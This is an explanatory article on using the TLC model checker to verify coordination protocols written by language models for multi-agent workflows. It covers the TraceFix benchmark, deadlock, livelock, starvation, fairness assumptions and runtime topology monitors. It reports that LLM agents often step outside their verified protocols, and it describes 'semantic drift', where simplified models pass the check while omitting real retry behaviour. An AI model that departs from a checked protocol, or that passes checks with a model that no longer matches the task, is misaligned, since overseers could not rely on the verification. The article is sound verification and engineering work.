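Xia and colleagues built TraceFix to apply TLC to protocols that a language model writes. The model, Claude Opus 4.6 in their experiments, reads a task description in plain language and produces a topology. Once the validator has accepted the topology, TraceFix generates a PlusCal outline with one process per agent. The model fills in each process with ready-made operations for sending, receiving, acquiring and releasing. The reviewer from the software team would look roughly like this:

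```
rev_loop: receive(dev_to_rev, msg);
          if (msg = "finished") { goto Done; };
verdict:  either { send(rev_to_dev, "approved"); }
          or     { send(rev_to_dev, "revise"); };
          goto rev_loop;
```

The `either`/`or` construct represents a decision by the language model. Nobody can calculate what a reviewer agent will decide about a draft, so the protocol lists the possible decisions and TLC explores them all. Even if the reviewer approves 99 drafts in 100, the search covers what happens when it does not approve one. TLC treats both these decisions and the timing of the other agents as points where the execution can branch.

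TraceFix has TLC check four main properties:

- **Mutual exclusion:** two agents never hold the same lock.
- **Deadlock freedom:** the workflow never reaches a state in which no agent can act and some agent has not finished.
- **No orphan locks:** no lock remains taken when the agents terminate.
- **Channel drainage:** no message is left unread once all the agents have completed.

When TLC finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample, the topology (the agents, locks and channels) and the PlusCal code, and revises the code. It may impose an order on the locks, add a missing message or restructure a loop, but it doesn't change the topology. TLC then checks the revised protocol from the beginning, and the cycle repeats until TLC finds no violation. The whole process took about ten minutes per task on average and cost $4.33.

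The counterexample is much more useful to the model than a report that a run timed out. For the two writers, it would have two steps, in which writer 1 takes the draft and then writer 2 takes the figures. A log of the stalled run might contain the same two events among hundreds of others, with nothing to mark them as the cause.

### Which protocols failed, and why

The benchmark has 48 tasks, made up of 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty each. The scenarios range from co-writing a document to running a semiconductor plant. Thirty of the 48 protocols (62.5%) passed TLC at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 for easy tasks, 12 of the 16 for medium tasks and 4 of the 16 for hard ones. The other 18 passed after repair. Eleven needed one repair, four needed two, two needed three, and a build workflow with seven agents needed four.

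Those 18 protocols took 29 repair attempts in total. Deadlocks prompted 20 of them. Five followed searches that ran out of time, three followed PlusCal syntax errors, and one followed a message left in a channel.

None of the nine tasks with locks but no channels needed repair. One of them was the *dining philosophers*, a classic exercise in which each philosopher at a round table needs the forks on both sides to eat. With seven philosophers, the protocol has about 867,000 states. The model's first attempt had the philosophers take the forks in a set order, and Xia and colleagues note that alphabetical lock ordering is a well-known pattern that language models reproduce reliably. Going by these results, a model would probably get the two writers' locks right if it had nothing else to coordinate. The circular wait between a developer and a CI agent occurred in a benchmark task that had 19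 message channels as well as four locks.

Most of the deadlocks came from messages, and two patterns account for 13 of the 20. One of them, with seven cases, involves an agent that commits to a source before it knows whether a message is coming. Suppose a reviewer should handle a request from developer A or developer B, whichever arrives. These two fragments look almost the same:

```
(* can get stuck *)
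r1: either { r2: receive(from_a, msg); }
    or     { r3: receive(from_b, msg); };

(* repaired *)
r1: either { receive(from_a, msg); }
    or     { receive(from_b, msg); };
```

In the upper version, the step at `r1` only picks a branch. The reviewer can commit to developer A, who may have nothing more to send, and then wait at `r2` while B's request sits in the other queue. In the repaired version, the reviewer chooses a branch and receives the message in one step. A PlusCal process can take a branch of `either` only if that branch's statements in the step can run, so the reviewer takes whichever message is there.

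Feio and colleagues use the standard terms for this distinction, *internal choice* and *external choice*. In an internal choice, a process may pick any branch regardless of what the others are doing. In an external choice, it can pick only a branch whose communication can go ahead. A verdict on a draft is an internal choice, and waiting for the first of several messages is an external one. The model needs to match what the agent can do. If the agent's only tool waits on one named channel, the upper version is accurate and the deadlock is real. Rewriting the model without giving the agent a tool that waits on several channels would remove the deadlock from TLC's report but not from the workflow.

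In the other pattern, which has six cases, a central agent stops too soon because it expects a fixed number of messages and exits after the last one. Then a tool call fails elsewhere and another agent repeats its request, but the central agent is no longer running to read it.

### Ninety-seven steps to a deadlock

The survey-paper workflow, with seven agents, six locks and 17 channels, has this second fault because its data analyst exits while a researcher may still need figures. TLC's counterexample is 97 steps long. The workflow stalls only if the analyst finishes its whole cycle before the reviewer sends the last researcher back for new data, so a test in which the reviewer accepts every section immediately would never reveal the fault.

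The first repair replaced the analyst's fixed count with a completion flag for each researcher and let the analyst take requests from them in any order. This was not enough because the reviewer had a similar fault. It counted approvals and could stop while a researcher still needed it. The second repair gave the reviewer the same kind of flags and added a "review_done" message. TLC then explored 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

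Both repairs add a message that marks the end of the sequence, so the workflow no longer relies on a guess about how many messages will arrive. Xia and colleagues made the same change in the software workflow whose reviewer stopped after three approvals. They observe that early exits and circular lock dependencies usually pass manual testing.

### Bounds on the search

The protocols in the benchmark ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, the count for the survey workflow. TLC checked the median task in less than a second and every task in less than a minute. Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not track the number of states, but the three slowest checks, at 45 to 57 seconds, were all on protocols with more than two million states. In the scenario where developers share code modules, the count rises from 525 states with three agents to about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million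 with seven, roughly an eightfold increase for each additional agent. At that rate, the scenario would have about a billion states with ten agents.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that applied model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, whose plans may involve hundreds of actions. TraceFix keeps its models small by modeling only coordination. An agent may read 50 files and rewrite 20 of them between two labels, and TLC treats all of that work as one step. When several agents follow identical rules, TLC can also save work by treating states that differ only in which agent is which as the same state. Lamport warns that TLC does not check whether the agents are interchangeable. Three developers are not interchangeable if one of them has priority for the lock.

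A TraceFix channel can hold any number of messages, so the number of states could be infinite. Xia and colleagues therefore cap each channel, at three messages by default, and describe the cap as an invariant. If an execution would put a fourth message in a channel, TLC reports a violation instead of skipping that execution.

Xia and colleagues tested whether this cap hides faults by checking five hard tasks at caps of three, five and seven, with a five-minute limit per run. Four tasks passed at every cap. The fifth, a manufacturing workflow with 16 channels, timed out at all three. They describe the five as the hard tasks with the densest channels, but their own inventory includes a document-writing task with 24 channels, more than any they tested.

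In this test, the searches at caps of five and seven could not have found anything new if the cap is an invariant. A protocol that passes at three would never have more than three messages in any channel, so all three searches would visit exactly the same states. The manufacturing workflow timed out even at the default cap, yet the main results count it as verified in less than a minute. Xia and colleagues say that some hard tasks need a lower cap or simpler retries to fit the time available. But lowering the cap makes a successful search smaller only if it cuts off part of the search, and a pass then covers only the executions that stay within the cap.

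Someone reviewing a TLC configuration should therefore check whether each cap is an invariant or a constraint. TLC reports any state that exceeds an invariant cap, but it stops exploring at a state that exceeds a constraint cap and doesn't report a deadlock further on.

The number of agents is also a bound, and small changes to it can matter. In a tutorial on learning.tlapl.us, producers and consumers share a buffer of limited size. The original algorithm is free of deadlock only if twice the buffer's capacity is at least the total number of producers and consumers. A buffer that holds one item is therefore safe with one producer and one consumer, but adding a second consumer makes a deadlock possible. TLC finds this deadlock by checking the invariant that the producers and consumers are never all waiting at once. The tutorial infers the rule from a limited set of configurations and says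 that this does not prove it for every size. Likewise, an agent workflow that passed with two developers needs another check before a third joins.

### What a clean result leaves open

A model checker's result applies to the intended workflow only if the model describes that workflow accurately. Five of TraceFix's repair attempts responded to a search timeout rather than a protocol fault. For these, Xia and colleagues lowered the queue caps or simplified the retries in the model, while the simulated tasks kept the original retries. They call the result *semantic drift*. The guarantee still holds for the simplified model, but that model may omit behaviour the task needs. If a model omits the retry after a failed build, TLC cannot find a deadlock that begins with that retry.

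The four properties do little to expose this kind of simplification, because even a protocol whose agents all stop immediately would pass them. TLC checks whether the paper gets written only if the designer adds a property requiring it.

Writing the right specification is hard for language models too. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) had models write TLA+ from plain descriptions and used TLC to check the results against properties chosen in advance. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it also received the names that the specification should use. TraceFix's 62.5% is not directly comparable, because its models fill in a prepared outline and their output is checked against the same few general properties on every task. The gap is still a reason for a person to compare the PlusCal code with the task before relying on a pass.

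Some harmful executions violate none of the four properties. In an example from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026), an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the old one. Nothing is stuck, no two agents hold the same lock, and every message may have arrived. Khan defines this fault, *stale generation*, and three related ones in TLA+, and TLC produced a counterexample for each with two agents and at most four operations.

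A designer can add an invariant against stale generation to a model like the ones above if the model records what each agent has read. Holding a lock from the read to the write prevents stale generation, but in Khan's experiments it multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with one LLM and 2.3 with another. Holding locks longer also makes a circular wait more likely.

Xia and colleagues' table of four properties lists livelock and starvation as limitations of the deadlock check. For example, if the two writers' lock requests return "busy" and the writers keep retrying, each retry counts as a step. Once each writer holds one lock, both can still move, but neither will ever finish. The model has the same 13 states as before, and TLC reports no deadlock, even without a watcher.

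The search misses starvation for a similar reason. If writer 1 starts again after every edit and always takes the draft before writer 2 can, some agent can move in every state, so the search reports no deadlock. Livelock and starvation are both cycles in the graph of reachable states, and a search that only tests whether each state satisfies the invariants and has a next step does not look for cycles.

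## Checking that work gets finished

A model checker can find livelock and starvation by looking for loops in the graph of reachable states, but only if the designer has stated what the workflow should achieve. The earlier example of two writers and two locks is large enough to show this.

### Two writers who keep backing off

Suppose that a writer who finds its second lock taken now releases the first one and starts again. In PlusCal, writer 1 becomes:

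```
process (Writer1 = "w1") {
  a1: await draft = "free";  draft := "w1";
  a2: if (figures = "free") { figures := "w1"; }
      else { draft := "free"; goto a1; };
  a3: draft := "free";  figures := "free";
}
```

Writer 2 has the same rules with the locks swapped. Neither writer waits while holding a lock, so they can no longer deadlock. The model still has 13 reachable states, every unfinished one has a next step, and every invariant of the original version holds. TLC reports no error. But once each writer holds one lock, the following steps can repeat for ever:

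| Step | What happens | Draft | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Each writer holds one lock | writer 1 | writer 2 |
| 1 | Writer 1 finds the figures taken and releases the draft | free | writer 2 |
| 2 | Writer 1 takes the draft again | writer 1 | writer 2 |
| 3 | Writer 2 finds the draft taken and releases the figures | writer 1 | free |
| 4 | Writer 2 takes the figures again | writer 1 | writer 2 |

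The loop has two exits. After step 1, writer 2 could take the draft and finish, and after step 3, writer 1 could take the figures. If either writer is equally likely to act next, half of all back-offs lead out of the conflict. The chance of $k$ returns to it in a row is

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{2^k},$$

which is one in 1,024 for ten returns. A test with random timing would show a few wasted retries and then a finished paper.

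Real agents don't decide at random who acts next, and they usually need separate tool calls to ask for a lock and to release one. If both writers ask before either releases, both back off, and identical agents in lockstep will repeat this forever. The model above leaves out that execution because it treats asking and releasing as one step. If its writers take strict turns, writer 1 releases the draft and writer 2 immediately finds it free. As with the lock files, each call needs its own label.

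### How a model checker finds the loop

To detect the livelock, the designer adds a property that requires both writers to finish:

```
Finished == <>(pc["w1"] = "Done" /\ pc["w2"] = "Done")
```

The symbol `<>` means "eventually". Only an infinite execution can violate this property. A finite model has finitely many states, so an infinite execution must keep returning to some of them. If any execution violates the property, then so does one that consists of a finite path followed by a repeating loop. For the writers, the path has two steps, in which each writer takes its first lock, and the table shows the loop.

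Farahat (2026), in *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings*, sums up the standard method as reducing temporal properties to the detection of cycles in a finite graph. It works like this:

1. Build a small automaton that accepts exactly the executions that violate the property.
2. Pair each state of the workflow with each state the automaton could be in at that point.
3. Search the combined graph for a reachable loop that the automaton accepts and the fairness assumptions allow.

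For `Finished`, this amounts to removing the finished state and looking for a loop in the rest.

Without any fairness assumptions, TLC reports an execution in which neither writer ever does anything. Weak fairness rules that out. It also rules out a shorter loop, in which writer 1 backs off and retakes the draft while writer 2 does nothing, because writer 2 could have acted at every point. A loop is weakly fair if, for each step the assumption covers, it either takes the step or passes through a state where the step is impossible. Strong fairness is stricter, requiring that the loop either take the step or never pass through a state where the step is possible.

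The four-step loop satisfies both fairness conditions, even the strong one, because "try the second lock, or else release the first" is a single step that each writer takes in every round.

A small change to the model reverses this result. The designer can make "take the figures" a separate step for writer 1 and assume strong fairness for it. That step becomes possible after every third step of the loop, but writer 1 never takes it, so the loop counts as unfair and the property passes. Weak fairness would still allow the loop, because the step doesn't stay possible.

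Fairness therefore depends on how the model divides behaviour into steps. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) compares six ways to do this, including by action, by program instruction and by component. In one example, a single component can repeat action *a* or end with action *b*. Fairness to the component lets it choose *a* forever, while fairness to each action forces it to choose *b* eventually. Anyone who reads that a workflow "terminates under strong fairness" needs to know which steps the assumption covers.

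Liveness checks also take more time and memory than safety checks. A search for bad states can discard a transition after following it, but a search for loops needs both states and transitions. Pairing states with the automaton also makes the graph larger. TLC's shortcut for interchangeable agents is unsafe for liveness checks, because merging states can hide a real loop or create a false one. Retry loops were already a problem in TraceFix's safety-only runs. Xia and colleagues report that all five repair attempts that followed a search timeout were on hard tasks with retry loops and branching decisions.

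### A writer who never gets the draft

A small change to the repaired example makes starvation possible. Both writers still take the draft first and then the figures, so they can't deadlock, but now they start again after every edit. The model has five reachable states. In one loop, writer 1 takes the draft, takes the figures, releases both, and takes the draft again before writer 2 can, so writer 2 never edits anything.

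The appropriate property concerns one agent rather than the whole workflow:

```
Served == (pc["w2"] = "b1") ~> (pc["w2"] = "b2")
```

The symbol `~>` means "leads to", so this requires that whenever writer 2 needs the draft, it eventually gets it. Writer 2 can take the draft in only one of the loop's three states, so weak fairness allows the loop and strong fairness rules it out, as with the slow developer agent. Van Glabbeek and Höfner's example of two processes sharing a semaphore, a simple kind of lock, gives the same result.

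A first-come, first-served queue gives the real lock the strong fairness that the model only assumes. Writer 2 can always join the queue, so under weak fairness it eventually does. When writer 1 next releases the draft, only writer 2 can take it, and that step stays possible until it happens. With the queue in the model, weak fairness is enough to prove `Served`.

The queue works only if a request stays in it. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in rotation. A customer appears briefly at the third window each day, but always while the clerk is busy at another, so the clerk never serves anyone there even though the rotation looks fair. An agent that gets the answer "busy", leaves and tries again later is in the same position, because no record of its request remains. A lock tool that blocks, or that keeps the agent's place in the queue between calls, avoids this.

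Scheduling that is strongly fair in every case also needs more memory. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a proof that such a scheduler for $n$ windows needs at least $n!$ storage states, compared with $n$ for weak fairness. For ten agents this minimum is still small, at about 3.6 million states, which fit in 22 bits.

The writers who back off can solve their problem by taking the locks in the same order. A queue would not solve it, because the original deadlock would return if each writer kept its first lock while queuing for its second.

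### Whether to require termination

TraceFix checks no liveness properties, although its models already declare weak fairness for every agent. Xia and colleagues argue that requiring guaranteed termination "would reject correct protocols", because a reviewer may validly reject drafts forever. They add that deadlock freedom covers the most dangerous coordination failures.

They are right about an unconditional requirement that work gets finished. In the software team's protocol, the reviewer can answer "revise" every time, and a model checker would report that loop however well the agents coordinate. Forcing the reviewer to approve a bad draft would be worse than the loop. Their second argument is harder to assess because their runtime experiments count deadlocks and livelocks together.

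The objection does not apply to a conditional requirement. Termination can be demanded on the assumption that the reviewer eventually approves. The software team has a second loop, in which the developer returns to editing after a failed build, so it needs a second assumption. Write $\mathbf{F}\,p$ for "$p$ eventually happens" and $\mathbf{GF}\,p$ for "$p$ happens again and again without end". The requirement is then

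$$\big(\mathbf{GF}\,\text{review} \Rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,\text{approved}\big) \wedge \big(\mathbf{GF}\,\text{build} \Rightarrow \mathbf{GF}\,\text{passed}\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}\,\text{finished}.$$

The correct protocol passes. An endless execution would contain infinitely many reviews, and therefore infinitely many approvals, each followed by a build. Some build would then pass, and the developer would merge the code and stop. The faulty version, in which the reviewer leaves after its first approval, still fails because the developer can wait forever for a verdict. The two writers who back off also fail, because the assumption covers reviewers and builds, not locks.

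The fairness assumption has to apply specifically to approval. In TraceFix's PlusCal code, approving and rejecting are branches of one step, so a reviewer who always rejects still satisfies fairness for that step.

A fairness assumption may be false. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give an example in which Bob keeps phoning Alice, who can always either answer or do something else. Nearly every standard fairness assumption implies that they eventually talk, yet Alice may have decided never to speak to Bob again. They conclude that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default, but make an exception for cases such as a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel. No such protocol works if the channel loses every message, so without a fairness assumption a checker could not separate good designs from bad ones.

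Assuming that the reviewer will eventually approve lets the checker find faults in the rest of the protocol, but the result does not show that the model playing the reviewer will ever do so.

Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose a weaker default assumption, *justness*. If some agents can take a step together, eventually at least one of them takes part in some step. This guarantees that an agent working alone keeps making progress, however busy the others are, but not that a writer gets a contested lock.

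### Whether completion stays possible

A check can instead require only that the workflow can still finish from every state it can reach. This doesn't involve predicting what the reviewer will do. The review loop passes because a reviewer who has rejected a draft fifty times could still approve the next version.

This requirement is well known from research on business processes. A *workflow net* models a process as *places* that hold tokens and *transitions* that move them, with one initial place $i$ and one final place $f$. Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, define its central correctness condition as follows, where $m$ is any arrangement of tokens and $\to^*$ means any number of steps:

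$$\{i:1\} \to^* m \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; m \to^* \{f:1\}.$$

The usual definition of *soundness* includes this condition, which *Soundness of Workflow Nets* calls the "option to complete". The definition also requires that nothing is left over at the end and that every transition can occur in some execution.

For a finite model, the condition is easy to check by searching backwards from the finished state. The search marks that state, then repeatedly marks every state with a step to a marked state until no more qualify. The work can never finish from any reachable state left unmarked. *Agentproof* runs the same search on a workflow graph, but a search over full states also accounts for locks and messages. TLA+ formulas describe one execution at a time, so they can't express this condition directly. A designer using TLC would need to export the state graph and run the backward search on it.

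The search finds loops with no way out, such as the one in which each writer keeps its first lock and keeps requesting its second. It marks 12 of the 13 states, all except the one in which each writer holds a lock. It also finds the deadlock hidden by a watcher agent that polls forever, if "finished" refers only to the writers.

But the writers who release and retry pass the check, because the search marks all 13 states. From the state where they conflict, writer 1 can back off, writer 2 can take the draft and finish, and writer 1 can then do the same, in six steps total.

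This seems to contradict *Soundness of workflow nets* (van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, 2008), which states that soundness guarantees the absence of livelocks. The explanation is that livelock in a workflow net means a case is trapped in a cycle, as lecture slides from the University of Pisa (2024) define it, and writers who can leave their cycle at any time but happen not to are not trapped. Blondin and colleagues also quote an early informal description of soundness, according to which "the procedure will terminate eventually", but the formal condition requires only that it can terminate.

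The table compares the tests on three workflows. Both termination tests assume weak fairness.

| Workflow | No stuck states | Completion stays possible | Terminates | Terminates if the reviewer eventually approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers keep their lock and ask again | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Writers release their lock and retry | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Reviewer may reject for ever | passes | passes | fails | passes |

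Only the last test accepts the reviewer and rejects both pairs of writers, and it does so only if its assumption is narrow. Ciccone, Dagnino and Padovani (2022) use a broad one in *Fair Termination of Multiparty Sessions*. They disregard every execution in which an end always stays reachable but never comes. They prove that, under this assumption, a system is certain to end exactly when every reachable state has a path to an end. In their main example, a buyer may keep adding items to a shopping cart for ever, and a carrier can't act until the buyer pays. The assumption rules out the writers' endless retries as well as this endless shopping, so a test that used it would not reject the retry loop. "End" here means any state without a next step, including a deadlock, so the result has to be combined with a deadlock check.

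Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that three conditions are equivalent for finite models: completion stays possible from every state, strong fairness for each individual transition guarantees completion, and the workflow finishes with probability 1 for any positive transition probabilities. This is why the two writers escape under random scheduling.

Probability 1 is a weaker promise than it sounds. A reviewer who accepts each draft with a chance of 1% will accept one eventually, but only after 100 rounds on average. The equivalence also depends on fixed probabilities in a finite model. Suppose the reviewer's context fills up with past complaints, and the chance of acceptance falls from 1/4 in the first round to 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Acceptance is possible in every round, yet the chance that it never comes is

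$$\prod_{n=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{n^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Estimating such chances requires data from real runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes *AgentGuard*, a tool that learns a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and checks quantitative properties against that model.

A possibility check misses starvation too. In the loop where writer 1 always retakes the draft, every state still has a path to one where writer 2 gets it.

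Whether a workflow can always finish also depends on how many jobs are in progress. One of Blondin and colleagues' nets can always finish if it starts with one token but can get stuck if it starts with two, while another can get stuck with one but not with two. If a workflow will handle several tasks at once, the check needs to model several tasks.

Deciding soundness for nets in general is much harder than a backward search suggests, because a small net can have an enormous number of states. Blondin and colleagues prove that deciding classical soundness can take memory exponential in the size of the net. If some transitions can empty a place all at once, as a "cancel everything" command might clear a queue, no algorithm can decide soundness in every case. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) proved this for the last standard variant that was still open. Limiting the queues makes the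 model finite, so soundness becomes decidable.

### Limiting the number of retries

A designer can also remove endless loops from the protocol. For example, after the reviewer rejects a draft three times, the task goes to a person. The requirement becomes "within three verdicts, the draft is approved or escalated". Like a deadline, this limit turns a liveness requirement into a safety property.

If every loop has such a limit, every execution eventually stops, so an ordinary deadlock search can prove termination. TraceFix could check such protocols without liveness properties. But the limits make the model bigger. A counter from 0 to 3 multiplies the number of states by up to four, and three such counters by up to 64.

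Xavier and colleagues' *Agentproof* supports rules of this form. The rule "a -> F[<=k] b" means that *b* must follow *a* within $k$ steps, and the tool compiles it into an automaton with $k+2$ states. When a running workflow breaks a rule, the tool can warn, block, halt or escalate. Its static check is less suited to retry limits, because it assumes the workflow might take any conditional edge in the graph. If the limit is in an agent's code rather than the graph, the check would follow the revision loop past the limit and report a violation that can't occur. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often such false alarms occur.

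Some details decide whether a limit works:

- **Where the counter resets.** If the software team limits rejections to three per review and starts counting again after each failed build, the agents can alternate between approvals and failed builds for ever. The outer loop needs its own limit.
- **What escalation releases.** A writer who gives up must release its lock, or the others may wait until a person responds.
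- **Whether several agents can give up together.** In the one-step model of the two writers, at most one can, because its departure frees the lock the other needs. If asking and releasing are separate calls, both can get their last "busy" and give up.
- **Calls that never return.** A limit on rounds has no effect if a model call hangs, since the next round never begins. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* leaves such calls to future work and expects timeouts to be essential.

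A limit also stops some work that would have succeeded. If each draft has a 50% chance of being accepted, a limit of three rejections sends one task in eight to a person, and a limit of five sends one in 32. Those people need time to handle the tasks, or the unfinished work collects in another queue.

TLC can also check for starvation by using a bound. The model can count how often writer 1 gets the draft after writer 2 has asked for it, and an invariant can require that this count never exceed one. The first-come, first-served queue satisfies this invariant, and TLC can check it without any fairness assumption.

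### Livelock in rings of any size

All of these checks apply to a fixed number of agents. For one class of protocols, Farahat gives a test that can rule out livelock for any number of agents.

The processes form a ring, and each can read only its own value and its predecessor's. A protocol is a finite set $T$ of rules $(p, o, w)$, meaning "if the predecessor's value is $p$ and your own is $o$, write $w$". In the basic version, all processes follow the same rules, and a process that has acted can't act again until its predecessor's value changes. A livelock is an execution that repeatedly returns the whole ring to an earlier configuration without reaching an acceptable state.

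Klinkhamer and Ebnenasir had proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such protocol, whether some ring size allows a livelock. Farahat's test therefore can't always give an answer. It builds a graph of pairs, each combining a rule with a rule the predecessor could have used to write the value it reads. The graph has at most $|T|^2$ nodes, however long the ring is. The test then works in two stages:

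1. Delete every link that lies on no cycle, and every link whose predecessor's part has no matching link further back. Repeat until nothing changes. If no links remain, no ring of any size can livelock, because any livelock would leave links that this process can't delete.
2. If some links remain, follow individual cycles back from each process to its predecessor. If this leads to a cycle already visited, the processes in between form a ring that livelocks. If no cycle closes in this way, the answer is "inconclusive".

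The first stage takes polynomial time. Farahat tried the method on 4,349 protocols and found no errors when comparing the results with exhaustive searches of rings of up to six processes. The abstract describes the method as conclusive in every case, but the paper reports one inconclusive result, on a protocol built from a set of tiles that can cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. The search examined more than 5,000 cycles for that protocol, and none closed.

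Few agent workflows have this form. The two writers don't, because each can affect the other. A closer match would be a ring of identical agents that each read the previous agent's status and then update their own, using a fixed table for every decision. Farahat extends the method to rings with one special process and to processes that can act several times in a row.

A "livelock" verdict still needs interpretation. The algorithm's input is only the rules, with no list of acceptable states, so it can't distinguish harmful repetition from intended repetition. For example, it reports livelock for Dijkstra's token ring, an algorithm designed to pass a token around forever. Agents that take turns by passing the right to edit around a ring should also keep passing it indefinitely.

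## Holding running agents to the checked protocol

A model checker's result applies to a protocol, but LLM agents don't execute a protocol the way a processor executes a program. Each agent receives its part as text and decides at every turn what to do next. It may skip a step or take two in the wrong order, which may produce a run that the model checker never examined.

TraceFix copies each agent's verified PlusCal process word for word into the agent's system prompt, along with a list of the channels and locks the agent may use. While the agents run, a *topology monitor* inspects every send, receive, acquire and release. It rejects any operation that names an undeclared channel or lock, or a label that the channel doesn't carry. The locks are real blocking locks, so two agents can't hold the same one even if both ignore their prompts. Only the prompts govern the rest, which Xia and colleagues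 list as step order, lock order, handshakes and how agents wait for messages.

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of operations that the topology permits, and $\mathcal{L}$ the set of operation sequences that the checked protocol can produce. The monitor accepts permitted operations in any order, which is the much larger set $\mathcal{E}^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} \subset \mathcal{E}^* .$$

TLC searched only $\mathcal{L}$. Once a run leaves that set, TLC's finding that no state is stuck no longer covers it.

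### Four runtimes compared

To find out how much this gap matters, Xia and colleagues ran their 48 benchmark tasks under four arrangements:

- With the *topology monitor*, agents have the verified protocol in their prompts and perform their own coordination operations, which the monitor checks.
- With a *mediator*, a separate component performs all lock and channel operations on the agents' behalf, so they can't break the coordination rules.
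- With *prompts alone*, agents have the same tools and the same kind of prompts as under the topology monitor, but the runtime checks only that the tool they call exists.
- With *free chat*, agents share a chat room and have no locks, channels or coordination tools.

Two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, played the agents. Each task ran with no injected faults, with one and with two, and each combination ran three times, which makes 3,456 runs in total. A fault is a domain tool that fails when an agent calls it, such as a compile error or an instrument that won't calibrate. Every task has a list of objectives, such as a successful build or a completed review. These are the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per runtime:

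| | Topology monitor | Mediator | Prompts alone | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | 8.8% | 4.5% | 21.1% | 32.6% |
| Runs meeting every objective | 81.5% | 44.7% | 69.7% | 29.3% |
| Average share of objectives met | 89.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| Tool calls that hit a resource another agent held | 3.2% | 1.9% | 7.3% | 61.2% |
| Lock violations in all runs | 0 | 0 | 8 | 879 |
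| Tool calls per run | 62 | 53 | 70 | 203 |
| Seconds per run | 93 | 125 | 136 | 229 |

The comparison between the topology monitor and prompts alone is the cleanest because only the topology check differs. Adding the check lowered the stall rate by 12.3 percentage points and raised full completion by 11.8 points. Agents with the whole protocol in their prompts still attempted 1,354 operations outside the topology, about three per run. With gpt-5-nano, the number rose to 2,350, more than five per run.

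Enforcement also mattered more with the weaker model. Switching to gpt-5-nano lowered average completion by about 15 points with the topology monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with prompts alone or free chat. As a result, the mediator did better than prompts alone with gpt-5-nano, though it had done worse with the stronger model.

### Why the fewest stalls did not mean the most finished work

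Runs with the mediator stalled about half as often as runs with the topology monitor, but they also completed about half as many tasks. With the mediator, 44.7% of runs met every objective and 4.5% stalled, so at least 50.8% did neither. The minimum was 9.7% with the topology monitor and 9.2% with prompts alone.

Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to how each setup handles unexpected failures of domain tools. The topology monitor restricts only coordination, so an agent can respond to a failure in its own way. The mediator cannot adapt, so objectives remain unfinished. Its runs met 78.4% of objectives on average, which fits this explanation, since most runs got far and then missed the last few objectives.

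The mediator has the lowest stall rate but leaves half the work incomplete, so stall and completion rates need to appear together. Xia and colleagues write on their project page that the topology monitor matches or exceeds the other runtimes "across all metrics", but their table contradicts this for stalls and contention.

Another option is to avoid running agents concurrently. A single agent doing a whole task had no other agent to wait for. It took about 304 seconds instead of 93, but cost about $0.10 per run instead of $0.19.

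### What checking the protocol added

Xia and colleagues also tested whether passing TLC matters, which the comparison of runtimes doesn't show. For each of 15 tasks, they ran two versions of the protocol under the topology monitor, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. Of the 135 runs with failed protocols, 31.1% ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of the 135 runs with protocols that passed. Average completion was 72.6% with the failed protocols and 82.1% with those that passed.

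TraceFix's repairs don't change the topology, so the monitor accepts the same operations for both versions. The stall rate must therefore have fallen by roughly half because the agents' prompts gave better instructions, even though nothing forced the agents to follow them.

The gap between versions was larger with injected faults than without them, as expected if the defects lie in retry paths that agents take only after something fails. The benefit was clearest for tasks whose original fault was a deadlock. Results were mixed for tasks where TLC had run out of time, because some of those repairs had simplified the model instead of fixing a coordination fault. The verified versions stalled more often in this comparison than across the whole benchmark (8.8%), probably because it included only tasks with a version that failed TLC, and most of those tasks were hard.

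Task 6H shows how little a stall count can reveal about a single workflow. In this code-integration task, TLC found both the circular wait between a developer and a CI agent and the reviewer who leaves after three approvals. The table gives the average share of objectives met, with three runs at each fault level:

| Protocol | No faults | One fault | Two faults | Runs that stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
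| Passed TLC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 9 |
| Failed TLC | 100% | 79.2% | 70.8% | 0 of 9 |

The flawed protocol could deadlock, but did not in nine runs. This is weak evidence of safety because, even if the runs were independent, the result would be compatible at 95% confidence with a true deadlock rate as high as 28%.

The flawed protocol lost work once tools began to fail. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the two defects, but the repaired prompts also explicitly directed agents to a retry path after a failure. Those clearer instructions could have raised completion even if no run came near the deadlock. A tester would have seen a workflow that never hung but sometimes left objectives unmet after an error, and might have blamed the tools.

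### A permitted message at the wrong step

The topology monitor's remaining stalls raise the question of how agents can get stuck while every operation passes inspection. The software team's protocol gives a simple example. The developer should send "finished" to the reviewer only after merging the code. Suppose the developer sends it as soon as the reviewer approves. Leaving out the lock operations, the run continues like this:

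| Step | Operation | Right moment? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer sends "review_request" to the reviewer | yes |
| 2 | Reviewer replies "approved" | yes |
| 3 | Developer sends "build" to the CI agent | yes |
| 4 | Developer sends "finished" to the reviewer | no, nothing has been merged |
| 5 | Reviewer receives "finished" and stops | yes |
| 6 | CI agent replies "failed" | yes |
| 7 | Developer fixes the code and sends "review_request" | yes |
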